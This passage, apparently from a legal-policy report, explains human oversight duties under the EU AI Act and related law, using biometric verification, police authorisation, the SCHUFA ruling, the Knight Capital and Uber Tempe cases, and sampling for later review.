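If a stadium operator lawfully uses face recognition to find banned fans at the entrance, Article 14(5) bars it from taking any "action or decision" on a match until two people have confirmed it. "Action" probably covers more than a formal refusal of entry, and may include asking the visitor to step aside.

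Under Recital 73, the two people may work for different organisations, and the check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. It can be enough for the system's logs to record each verification automatically. However, the logs would record both verifications even if one or both people had not looked at the faces.

The checks have to be separate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the system produces 1,000 false matches and each verifier wrongly confirms 10% of them. One verifier alone lets 100 through, while two who judge independently let through 10. But if the second sees that the first said yes and therefore confirms half of those 100, 50 get through. Even verifiers who never speak to each other may fail on the same blurred pictures. A second check also leads to more wrongful rejections. If each verifier wrongly rejects 5% of the correct matches, the two together reject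 almost 10%.

The requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force therefore can't exempt itself just because the check is inconvenient. The recital's only explanation for the exception is the "specificities" of these areas. The exception can remove the second verifier in cases where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

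### Permission to search for a face

Police use of face recognition also requires another kind of approval, in which a judge or another authority approves the search rather than the individual matches.

Article 5 bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with a few exceptions. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, they may use it to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious offences. Even then, the member state must have passed a law that allows it. The police must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database, but in urgent cases they can register it after they start using it.

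Each use then needs prior authorisation from a judicial authority, or from an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The police submit a reasoned request. The authority may grant the request only if it is satisfied, based on objective evidence or clear indications, that the search is necessary and proportionate, and that the police have limited it to the time, place and people strictly necessary.

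In a justified emergency, the police can start a search before getting authorisation, but they must request it without undue delay and within 24 hours. Recital 35 describes an emergency as a situation where it is "effectively and objectively impossible" to get authorisation beforehand. The police must keep the search to the absolute minimum and explain why they did not ask earlier. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data from the search, including the results. The recital exempts from deletion any input they lawfully acquired under other laws, which presumably includes a suspect's photograph already on file.

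The 24-hour limit applies to the request, and Article 5 sets no deadline for the decision. Suppose the police respond to a bomb threat at noon on Saturday and stop a man two hours later because of a false match. They request authorisation that evening, and a judge refuses it on Monday morning. The police may have met the deadline, but the refusal comes almost two days after the stop. Deleting the man's data prevents the police from using it again but does not undo the stop. In urgent cases, the judge therefore reviews the use afterwards instead of approving it beforehand.

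Other rules apply when the police search recordings. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that real-time systems capture and compare faces live, while "post" systems work on material collected earlier, such as CCTV footage. Article 26(10), as given on the European Commission's page, requires police who search recordings for a particular suspect or convicted person to request authorisation beforehand, or without undue delay and within 48 hours. It doesn't limit the later request to urgent cases, so the police can apparently start searching first even when they could have waited.

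The legislators probably allowed the longer period because they regarded searching recordings as less intrusive than scanning everyone who crosses a square. Time pressure doesn't easily explain it, since a recording will usually still be there the next day. Article 26(10) also exempts the initial identification of a potential suspect, if it rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. Running a robber's face from a shop camera through a database seems to qualify.

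| Rule | What needs approval | Who approves it | Deadline | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(5) | Each match | At least two competent people | Before any action or decision | The deployer may not act on the match |
| Article 5(3) | Each live search by the police | A judicial or independent administrative authority | Before use; in an emergency, request within 24 hours | The police stop at once and delete all data, results and outputs |
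| Article 26(10) | Police searches of recordings for a particular suspect or convicted person | A judicial authority, or an administrative one subject to judicial review | Before use, or request within 48 hours | The police stop at once and delete the linked personal data |

A judge who authorises a search doesn't see the matches it later produces. If national law has lifted the two-person check, a single officer may be the only person who examines a match before the police act on it. Articles 5 and 26(10) both forbid any decision with an adverse legal effect that is based solely on the system's output, so an arrest needs some further support, though neither article specifies how much.

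National authorities must report to the Commission each year how many authorisation decisions judges and other authorities made on real-time searches, and with what result. These reports may at least make it possible to see whether judges ever refuse a request. If every one of several hundred requests were approved, that could be the result of careful police work or lax review, but someone would have a reason to find out which. Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the Digital Omnibus did not change its rules on authorisation. Article 26(10) will apply only from December 2027.

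### When a decision is "solely" automated

Outside biometrics, the strongest legal reason to have a person approve an output before it takes effect comes from data protection law. Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's recitals give the example of an online credit application refused without any human intervention.

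Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least ask for a human to intervene, usually after the decision has been made. If no exception applies, the organisation needs to involve a human in making the decision.

A bank could therefore have an employee sign every refusal and argue that its decisions are no longer solely automated. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this argument much harder in the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to businesses. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her.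 SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this arrangement. If the lender's refusal was the only decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of the score to OQ. The lender couldn't explain it either, because SCHUFA had never disclosed the logic.

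The CJEU closed the gap by holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the German court's account that lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was insufficient.

This affects where an approval gate has to be, because the bank's employee acts before the refusal takes effect but possibly after what the law treats as the decision. To change that, she would have to weigh the score against other evidence and sometimes depart from it, so that the bank no longer draws strongly on it. The Court set no percentage for this, so a bank whose staff overrule one low score in 20 can't be sure that is enough.

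Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, interpret the SCHUFA judgment as an assessment of the whole decision process. They argue that a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise, as long as the automated step was decisive. They conclude that a provider and a deployer can fulfil the AI Act's duties on automation bias and competent overseers and still produce a decision that Article 22 of the GDPR treats as automated. They think SCHUFA's scoring probably isn't an AI system under the Act, so the case does not interpret Article 14. But a welfare agency with a high-risk system would have to satisfy both laws.

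Article 22 of the GDPR may change. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the Commission's Digital Omnibus initiative as an attempt to amend parts of the AI Act and the GDPR. The Commission's GDPR proposal of November 2025 would let a company use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The regulation that the EU adopted in July 2026 amends the AI Act and the EU's aviation and machinery regulations but not the GDPR, so it did not enact this change.

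### Human review of passenger-data matches

EU law already requires human review before authorities act on automated screening of air passengers. Under the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, authorities compare airline booking data with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A person must review every positive match individually, as the European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains.

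A Belgian human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the system. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) limited the directive's powers to what is strictly necessary. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* describes how the Court required member states to set clear and objective criteria for human review, so that staff can verify whether a match is valid. People affected must also be able to decide, with full knowledge of the relevant facts, whether to go to court.

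The criteria give the officer a standard for checking the match. For example, a rule could require her to compare the date of birth and passport number before she refers anyone whose name matches a wanted person's. Without such a rule, two officers could treat the same match differently, and neither could show that she had done more than look at the screen.

Human review evidently stops many errors. According to Commission figures cited by the Court, reviewers in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated comparison were false matches. Staff who see that many false matches have good reason to doubt the next one, and they can often settle the question with a document the computer didn't use. The figure doesn't include false matches that the staff missed.

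### How often approvers change the result

Clerks in Poland had a similar power to correct a computer and hardly used it. From 2014, Polish job centres scored unemployed people's answers to a questionnaire and sorted them into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in 0.58% of cases. The explanations included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland abandoned the profiling in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis.

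Clerks who rarely change a system's output may still be reviewing it carefully. If a system is wrong in 0.58% of cases, a perfect clerk changes only 0.58% of them. A short questionnaire seems unlikely to have sorted the Polish unemployed that accurately, but nobody had an independent record of the correct profiles. An agency therefore has to plant errors or have a second person recheck a sample to find out whether human approval works.

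The Polish clerks formally satisfied the pre-harm reading of Article 14, since they could intervene before a profile deprived anyone of a training place, but their oversight may still not have been effective.

In 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, published an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a generic system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, though the participants' own biases still affected them. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded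 that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

The participants were people a company might appoint as overseers, so the result is more worrying than one from a student sample. However, this was an experiment, and nobody's job or loan depended on the answers.

Discrimination is also particularly hard to detect when a person approves outputs before they take effect. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of ten men and ten women who apply for a job, where the system selects four of the men and three of the women for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the 80% fairness threshold that a provider might set. But an approver who reads one application at a time doesn't see these rates. Even an approver who knows them may reasonably conclude that the selection was fair, because inviting one more woman would make the numbers equal.

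### Time pressure and automation bias

It is unclear how much giving approvers more time would help. Rosbach and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice. The advice improved their overall performance, but the researchers also measured a 7% rate of automation bias, in which experts gave up an initially correct estimate because of wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make it more severe, because the experts relied more heavily on the wrong advice. With only 28 participants, the study may have been too small to detect an effect on frequency.

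Time is one of many causes of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier list others from the psychological literature, such as tiredness, poor training, a confusing interface, and whether the person has to answer for the outcome. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls most of the rest. Yet Article 14(4)(b) addresses the provider, and requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to display a warning. They argue that the word "effectively" in paragraph 1 requires measures that reduce the bias, and that deployers share the duty for the causes they control.

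A warning would do little for an official who has to approve 100 files in a day, because at five minutes each they take more than eight hours. The agency could give her fewer files or more time, or show her the documents before the system's proposal. But if the provider fills the screen with warnings that the system may be wrong, she may start to reject correct proposals, which would also harm applicants.

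It is difficult to prove afterwards that automation bias caused a particular mistake. A single wrong approval rarely proves it, because careful officials also make mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the conditions in which people worked, including the time stamps of their decisions. If the time stamps showed that an official confirmed 40 refusals in four minutes, that would be clear evidence that she did not read the files.

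### Judges who review each output

A court that deploys a high-risk system to support its judges' decisions may want those judges to be the human overseers, because they are professionally independent, used to weighing evidence and required to give reasons. *Judges-in-the-loop* examines this arrangement, in which the judge reviews each output and decides whether to override, disregard or defer to it. After looking at judges' responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases, the article concludes that overseeing such a system is too big a task for these judges alone, and it proposes another way of involving judges in oversight.

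The article is a legal analysis and does not measure how many errors judges catch. But judges, like other approvers, see one case at a time, so they may never notice that a tool overestimates the risk that young defendants will reoffend.

Courts also have fewer ways to test whether human approval works. A benefits agency can recheck a file against the applicant's real income. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a judgment has no correct answer outside the legal process and can be assessed only through another legal procedure. An appeal court can reverse the judgment, but usually after it has begun to affect the defendant.

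## Monitoring and stopping a running system

A person cannot approve each output of a system that sends a thousand orders a second or keeps a car in its lane. Oversight of such a system during operation means that it acts by default while a person watches and can override or stop it. Whether that person can intervene before anyone is harmed depends on a series of steps, each of which takes time and can fail.

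### From signal to safe state

When an automated car drifts towards the edge of its lane, several things must happen for the driver supervising it to prevent a crash. The table lists these steps and shows which of the capacities in Article 14(4) each one depends on.

| Step | In the drifting car | Capacity in Article 14(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The cameras record that the car is too close to the lane marking | (a) Monitoring the system and detecting anomalies |
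| Alert | A chime sounds | (a) |
| Attention | The driver looks up and sees where the car is heading | (a) |
| Decision | She judges that the car will not correct itself | (a) Understanding the system's limits; (d) deciding to override it |
| Command | She turns the wheel or presses a stop button | (d) Overriding the output; (e) intervening or stopping the system |
| Safe state | She has control of the car, or it is standing away from traffic | (e) |

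In the European Commission's text, paragraph 4(a) requires that overseers can "duly monitor" the system, but it does not mention alerts or set a time limit for any step. A driver can't watch dozens of sensor readings and the road at the same time, so without a chime she may never get to make a decision. A provider might still argue that a live display of the readings is enough to meet the requirement.

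Under paragraph 4(d), the person overseeing the system can override a single output, while under paragraph 4(e) they can stop the whole system. The difference matters in a control room, where an operator who can only stop the system may hesitate to act on one doubtful output, because stopping would also halt all the correct ones.

The review time R in the timing model above covers the whole chain, up to the safe state, so a provider gains little by cutting the alert time from five seconds to one if the operator then needs ten minutes to work out what is wrong.

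### Why a safe halt differs from switching off

Article 14 does not define the "safe state" that paragraph 4(e) requires. A sensible interpretation is a condition in which neither the system nor anything it controls endangers anyone if nobody takes further action for a while.

An employer can usually switch off CV-sorting software safely at any time, because a recruiter can read the applications later. But if someone cuts the power to an automated car's driving computer at motorway speed, nobody is steering. To stop safely, the car has to keep steering and braking until it is stationary and away from traffic, or the driver has taken over. Part of the system must therefore keep working after the stop command, and the provider has to design and test that part in advance, because a deployer can hardly add it later.

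### The EU rules for algorithmic trading

EU financial law sets out rules for live oversight of algorithmic trading in much more detail than Article 14 does for AI. In algorithmic trading, software decides which securities to buy or sell, or how to place the orders. Annex III of the AI Act does not list this use, so Article 14 does not normally apply to it. But *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) shows how legislators combined human and automatic controls for a system far too fast for a person to approve each output.

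| When | What the investment firm must have in place |
|---|---|
| Before deployment | Authorisation by a designated person, and limits on the number of securities, the price, value and number of orders, the positions and the number of trading venues |
| Before each order | Automatic blocks on orders with an abnormal price, value or size, and a cap on the number of messages sent |
| After a set number of repeated executions | Automatic shutdown until a designated member of staff switches the system back on |
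| During trading | Live monitoring by the trader and by an independent risk function, with alerts within five seconds |
| In an emergency | A "kill functionality" that immediately cancels any or all unexecuted orders |
| After each trade | Continuous checks of the firm's market and credit risk, and comparison of its own logs with outside records |
| By the next trading day | Alerts about possible market manipulation |

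The regulation applies the five-second limit to the software and requires the people who respond only to act as soon as possible. According to a recital, this takes account of a reasonable level of efficiency and expense. The parallel regulation for trading venues explains that alerts have to come within five seconds "in order to be effective". Even an alert that meets the deadline is useless if the person who receives it doesn't know what to do or can't reach anyone with the authority to act. Under the rules for investment firms, compliance staff must be able to reach someone with access to the kill function at all times, or have access themselves, and the firm must periodically test its emergency contacts.

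The trader in charge of the algorithm and the risk function monitor the same trading. The trader knows the algorithm best but may not want to stop it, because stopping could cost money. The risk function must therefore not report to the trader, and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions.

The kill function cancels only unfilled orders. If the software has already bought a million shares, the firm still owns them after the stop, and their price may fall before it can sell them. The regulation therefore requires separate plans for managing open positions, and firms must be able to shut an algorithm down "without creating disorderly trading conditions". In trading, the safe state is a position the firm can afford to hold or can sell in an orderly way, and reaching it can take much longer than stopping the software.

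The later controls add to the earlier ones, so a firm that checks for manipulation the next morning must still keep its automatic blocks. Like the lifecycle reading of Article 14, the rules combine several measures, but they don't support a provider that wants to rely on later review alone.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because it could not stop its own software quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, described the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight had updated the program that split customers' orders and sent them to the market, but a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. An old function on that server became active again. It no longer registered when an order was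 complete, so it kept sending more.

The program turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm had unintentionally made net purchases of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in others.

The failures run through almost every step of the chain:

- **Signal and alert.** From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, all before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
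- **Attention.** When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. But their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and lagged behind when trading was heavy.
- **Decision.** The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight had no supervisory procedures for such an incident.
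- **Command.** While the program was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated the old function there as well and made the problem worse.

Knight's senior staff were looking at the right account within minutes, so closer attention alone would not have solved the problem. They had no rule for when to stop the program before they understood the cause. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The firm already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of another trading group.

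The program made nearly 1,500 trades a second on average, so an alert after five seconds would have come after about 7,400 trades. If the trades had come at an even pace, stopping the program after five minutes would have left Knight with about a ninth of the unwanted positions. Someone watching the trades could therefore have made the loss much smaller, but not prevented it entirely. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the new code's installation could have averted the day's events, as could a procedure that made the early emails part of Knight's monitoring. An automatic check before each order could also have blocked the erroneous ones.

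A US rule already required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders, but the legal duty alone did not protect Knight. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and footage from a camera facing the operator. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

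| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the classification several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but suppresses braking for one second and gives no alert | Still looking down |
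| About 1 | Still suppresses braking | Looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software discarded the woman's earlier positions each time it changed her classification, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had added the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. When full braking within the system's limits could not prevent a collision, the system was not designed to brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber therefore relied on the operator in the most dangerous situations.

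The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react to avoid hitting her. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of its operators, the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

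The operator had been streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the phone was. Yet when an alert signalled 19 minutes before the crash that the system was disengaging, she took control within three seconds. In the emergency, the first alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact.

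### How long drivers take to resume control

Three seconds is close to the average takeover time in research. The systematic review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds. Individual studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so no single figure suits every situation.

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 129 studies to find out what explains such differences. Drivers took over faster on average when the situation was more urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing something else that required them to look away. When average times were longer, they also varied more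 between drivers.

A provider that designs an alert for the average driver doesn't account for slower drivers. *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction* reports an experiment with automated cars in which drivers took 3.98 seconds on average to take over, but the slowest took 16.3 seconds. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the meta-analysis used averages, so individual drivers could have taken much longer, and that it measured how quickly people took over, not how well they then drove.

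After a person reacts, regaining control of a system can take many more seconds. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* found that drivers needed 3.12 seconds on average to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the vehicle. In the slowest case, regaining control after reacting took more than 21 seconds.

Some cars leave far less time than that. In tests with two real vehicles, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that when the cars reached the limits of what they could handle and left their lane, the request to take over came only about half a second beforehand. A driver who relied on the request would almost certainly have been too late.

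In Tempe, even an alert when the system recognised the emergency would have left the driver only 1.2 seconds. An alert when the radar first detected the woman would have left 5.6. A driver who started to brake 2.72 seconds after that earlier alert would have had 2.9 seconds left, and the car needed 2.1 to stop under full braking. The driver would have had 0.8 seconds to spare, but only by immediately braking as hard as possible. However, the system didn't yet treat the woman as an obstacle when the radar first detected her, and drivers would soon learn to ignore a chime that sounded for every object the car couldn't identify.

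### Monitors who have little to do

The NTSB treated the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which means paying too little attention to an automated system, usually because it rarely fails. This differs from automation bias, which is trusting a particular output too much, because a complacent monitor may not look at the output at all. Research cited by the NTSB found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. A provider that makes its system more reliable therefore can't assume that its human overseers will stay as vigilant as before.

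The NTSB concluded that humans are consistently very poor at monitoring automation for failures. It drew partly on studies of industrial monitoring and air traffic control, and had found driver inattention and overreliance on automation in two earlier crashes of partly automated cars. The one operator who watched a video at work is weak evidence about how well conscientious people monitor.

The way Uber organised the work made the problem worse. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, so operators had little reason to expect an emergency on a typical trip. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera in the car could have revealed the phone use, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

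Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways in which overseers can reduce harm. The least demanding is a handover, which means taking over when the AI system fails or reaches its limits. It is harder to detect the system's errors, and hardest to work with the system so well that the two do better together than either would alone. But even a handover requires the person to know what is happening around her. An operator who looks up from a phone one second before impact doesn't know this, even if she is a good driver.

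This means that a deployer has to assign a trained person under Article 26 and also check whether that person is still paying attention after an hour in which nothing has happened. Shorter shifts, regular practice with alerts, and having monitors do part of the task themselves may help, but none of these gives them more time to intervene.

### When live oversight comes early enough

On the pre-harm reading, live oversight is effective only if the whole chain can finish before the harm occurs, even when the overseer is slow. If an AI system controlling a district heating network makes a mistake, homes may take hours to become dangerously cold, so an operator who needs 20 minutes to notice the problem and switch to manual control is still in time.

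Emergency braking is at the other extreme. The operator in Tempe had every formal power she needed, since she could brake or steer at any moment. But an arrangement that depends on a person staying alert through long uneventful stretches is a poor basis for claiming that oversight is effective.

Trading lies between the two, because the harm grows with every trade. A person watching the trades cannot stop the first erroneous order but may be able to stop later ones. Whether this satisfies the pre-harm reading depends on what counts as harm. A firm can make a good case that it does if automatic limits keep the loss small until staff have had time to act. Knight had no such limit on the program, so each minute of delay added heavily to its losses.

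Providers of very fast systems can reasonably reply to the pre-harm reading that an automatic safeguard can act first and a human can then decide what happens next. The EU trading rules, for example, require a system to shut itself down after too many repeated executions and stay off until a designated person restarts it. In the terms used earlier, oversight works as a switch until something goes wrong and as a gate after that. The person does not have to react within seconds, because the system can safely stay off while they decide.

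The Tempe case supports this reply. Uber had turned off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking while its own driving system was on, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Without any response from the driver, its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done less well, but it would still have acted despite the operator's failure to do so.

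Automatic safeguards also need human backup because they react only to problems that their designers anticipated. Knight, for instance, had a limit on order prices, but it did not apply to the 212 orders that caused the loss. Automatic stops can also cause harm, as when a car brakes hard on a clear road and the driver behind runs into it. Uber had good reason to worry about false alarms, though its solution was unreasonable. Requiring a person to restart the system adds little protection if staff do so without finding the fault. The trading rules address a similar risk by restricting when a firm may submit an order that its controls have blocked. It may do so only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade, after the risk function has checked the order and a designated person has authorised it.

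Like a limit set in advance, an automatic brake can be part of the oversight arrangement, but paragraph 4(e) still calls for people who can intervene or stop the system themselves, where appropriate and proportionate. Leaving Volvo's braking switched on would have been the human decision that mattered most for the woman crossing the road, and someone at Uber could have made it months earlier without time pressure.

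After Uber resumed testing in December 2018, Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on while the car drove itself, and Uber was phasing out the one-second suppression. Each car again carried two operators, and a new camera system alerted the driver and notified a supervisor whenever the driver looked away from the road for several seconds.

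## Review by the provider or deployer after the event

Uber's changes after the Tempe crash came too late for the woman its car had killed, but they may have protected other pedestrians. Review after an output has taken effect, known as ex post oversight, can correct decisions the system has already made and improve the ones it makes next, but an organisation can easily do one without the other.

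### What reviewers do

For example, an agency's AI system might suspend benefit payments as soon as it flags a claim, and officials might review the results every month. They start with the logs, the records the system automatically keeps of its operation. Good logs let them reconstruct what data the system used for a claim, what it produced and what staff did next. They then draw a sample of suspensions and check each one against payslips or by phone with the claimant. They also compare figures for the whole month, such as how often staff reversed suspensions in each region or age group.

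If reviewers find that the system wrongly suspended a woman's payment, they can restore it and pay her what she missed. The system itself is unchanged, so her neighbour may lose his payment next month for the same reason. If they trace the error to the way the system reads part-time wages, the provider can fix that to protect the neighbour, but the fix won't repay people who have already lost money.

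To do both, the agency has to search its old decisions for everyone the fault affected. This step is easy to skip because the new figures look fine once the provider has fixed the fault. The search depends on logs that go back far enough.

A review can improve future decisions without changing the software. In the radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, a committee may limit the AI tool to certain groups of patients, or the clinical lead may suspend it for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor. But patients whose scans the tool has already misread will still have the wrong diagnosis unless the hospital also decides to re-examine old scans.

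### What a sample can detect

If 1% of outputs are wrong, the chance that all n outputs in a random sample are correct is 0.99^n, so the chance that the sample contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99^n. Reviewers may still overlook an error. For the last column, we assume that they notice 60% of the errors in the sample, as in the earlier example of benefit suspensions.

| Sample size | Chance that the sample contains an error | Chance that reviewers notice one |
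|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 26.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 45.2% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 83.6% |

An agency that checks 50 files and finds no errors has learned little. If 1% of files contained errors, even perfect reviewers would find none in a sample of 50 about 60% of the time. Finding no errors in 300 files is better evidence, but it shows only that the error rate is probably not much above 1%.

In a large system, a 1% error rate can still affect many people. If the system suspends 10,000 payments, 100 of the suspensions are wrong, and a sample of 300 contains about three of them. The agency learns that it has a problem and can restore three payments, but the other 97 households still go without theirs. Sampling is therefore mainly a way to improve later decisions. To help the 97, the agency has to find out what went wrong in the three cases and check the remaining suspensions for the same fault.

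The calculation also assumes that the errors are not concentrated in a small group. Suppose 2% of claimants are self-employed, and the system gets 30% of their cases wrong but everyone else's right. A random sample of 300 claimants would contain about six self-employed people and about two errors, which officials could mistake for bad luck. A separate sample of 50 self-employed claimants would contain about 15 errors.

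### Patterns that no single file shows

The strongest case for later review is that some faults can't be seen in any individual decision. Suppose a system assesses 10,000 eligible applicants, of whom 8,000 are native speakers of the national language and 2,000 are not. It wrongly refuses 1% of the native speakers and 4% of the others, or 80 people in each group. An official who read all 160 files would find the same number of similar mistakes in each group. She would have to divide each group's mistakes by its number of applicants to see that the non-native speakers were four times as likely to be wrongly refused.

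An ordinary sample would probably not show this either. A random 300 of these applicants would include about 240 native speakers and 60 others, with two or three errors in each group. If officials instead sampled 300 people from each group, they would expect about three errors among native speakers and 12 among the others. But by chance they might find five and nine, which would be too close to prove much. They might need several months of data to be confident, and the system would continue to refuse people wrongly while they collected it.

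Gaube and colleagues suggest monitoring a system over many decisions, including for fairness across groups and for model drift, where its performance changes over time. If a tool misses one more case in every thousand each month, a radiologist has no reason to doubt the tool's result on today's scan.

Patterns that are visible only in aggregate can sometimes be found before decisions take effect. An agency can compare groups in a test on past applications before launch, or in a batch of suspensions that it holds for five days. But it can't test in advance how the system will perform once the applicants change or the staff have become used to it. This is a good reason to add later review to earlier checks, but not to replace those checks.

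Reviewers also have to decide which differences count as unfair. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) that fairness has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once. For example, an agency may equalise wrongful refusals and find that wrongful approvals have become less equal. If it chooses its measure only after seeing the figures, it can pick the one that makes the system look best.

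Langer and colleagues see a similar danger when auditors assess the oversight itself. Without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one. Its review would be more credible if it had written down beforehand how many files it would check and what error rate would lead it to suspend the system.

### The duties that support later review

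The AI Act has a series of duties that make later review possible or require it.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically log relevant events | Over the system's lifetime |
| 19 and 26(6) | Provider and deployer | Keep the logs under their control | At least six months |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system, report risks and suspend use | Without undue delay once it has reason to see a risk |
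| 20 | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaches the Act | Immediately |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance | Throughout its lifetime |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents, investigate them and take corrective action | Report within 2, 10 or 15 days at most |

*Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires logs that help identify risks and monitor the system. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must show, among other things, which database the system searched and who verified the result. A provider of benefits software has more freedom, so its logs might record every flag but not whether an official overrode it. The agency would then have no easy way to find out how often its staff disagree with the system.

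Under Article 19, as given by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Six months is unlikely to be long enough for a system whose decisions people can challenge a year later.

In the European Commission's text, Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The paragraph does not require the deployer to reopen decisions already made using the system, although other laws may.

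The European Commission's *Article 20* page shows that the provider, too, must act without waiting for proof, as soon as it has reason to consider that its system breaches the Act. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes with the deployer that reported it. Article 20 requires the provider to correct the system but doesn't mention the people the system has already affected.

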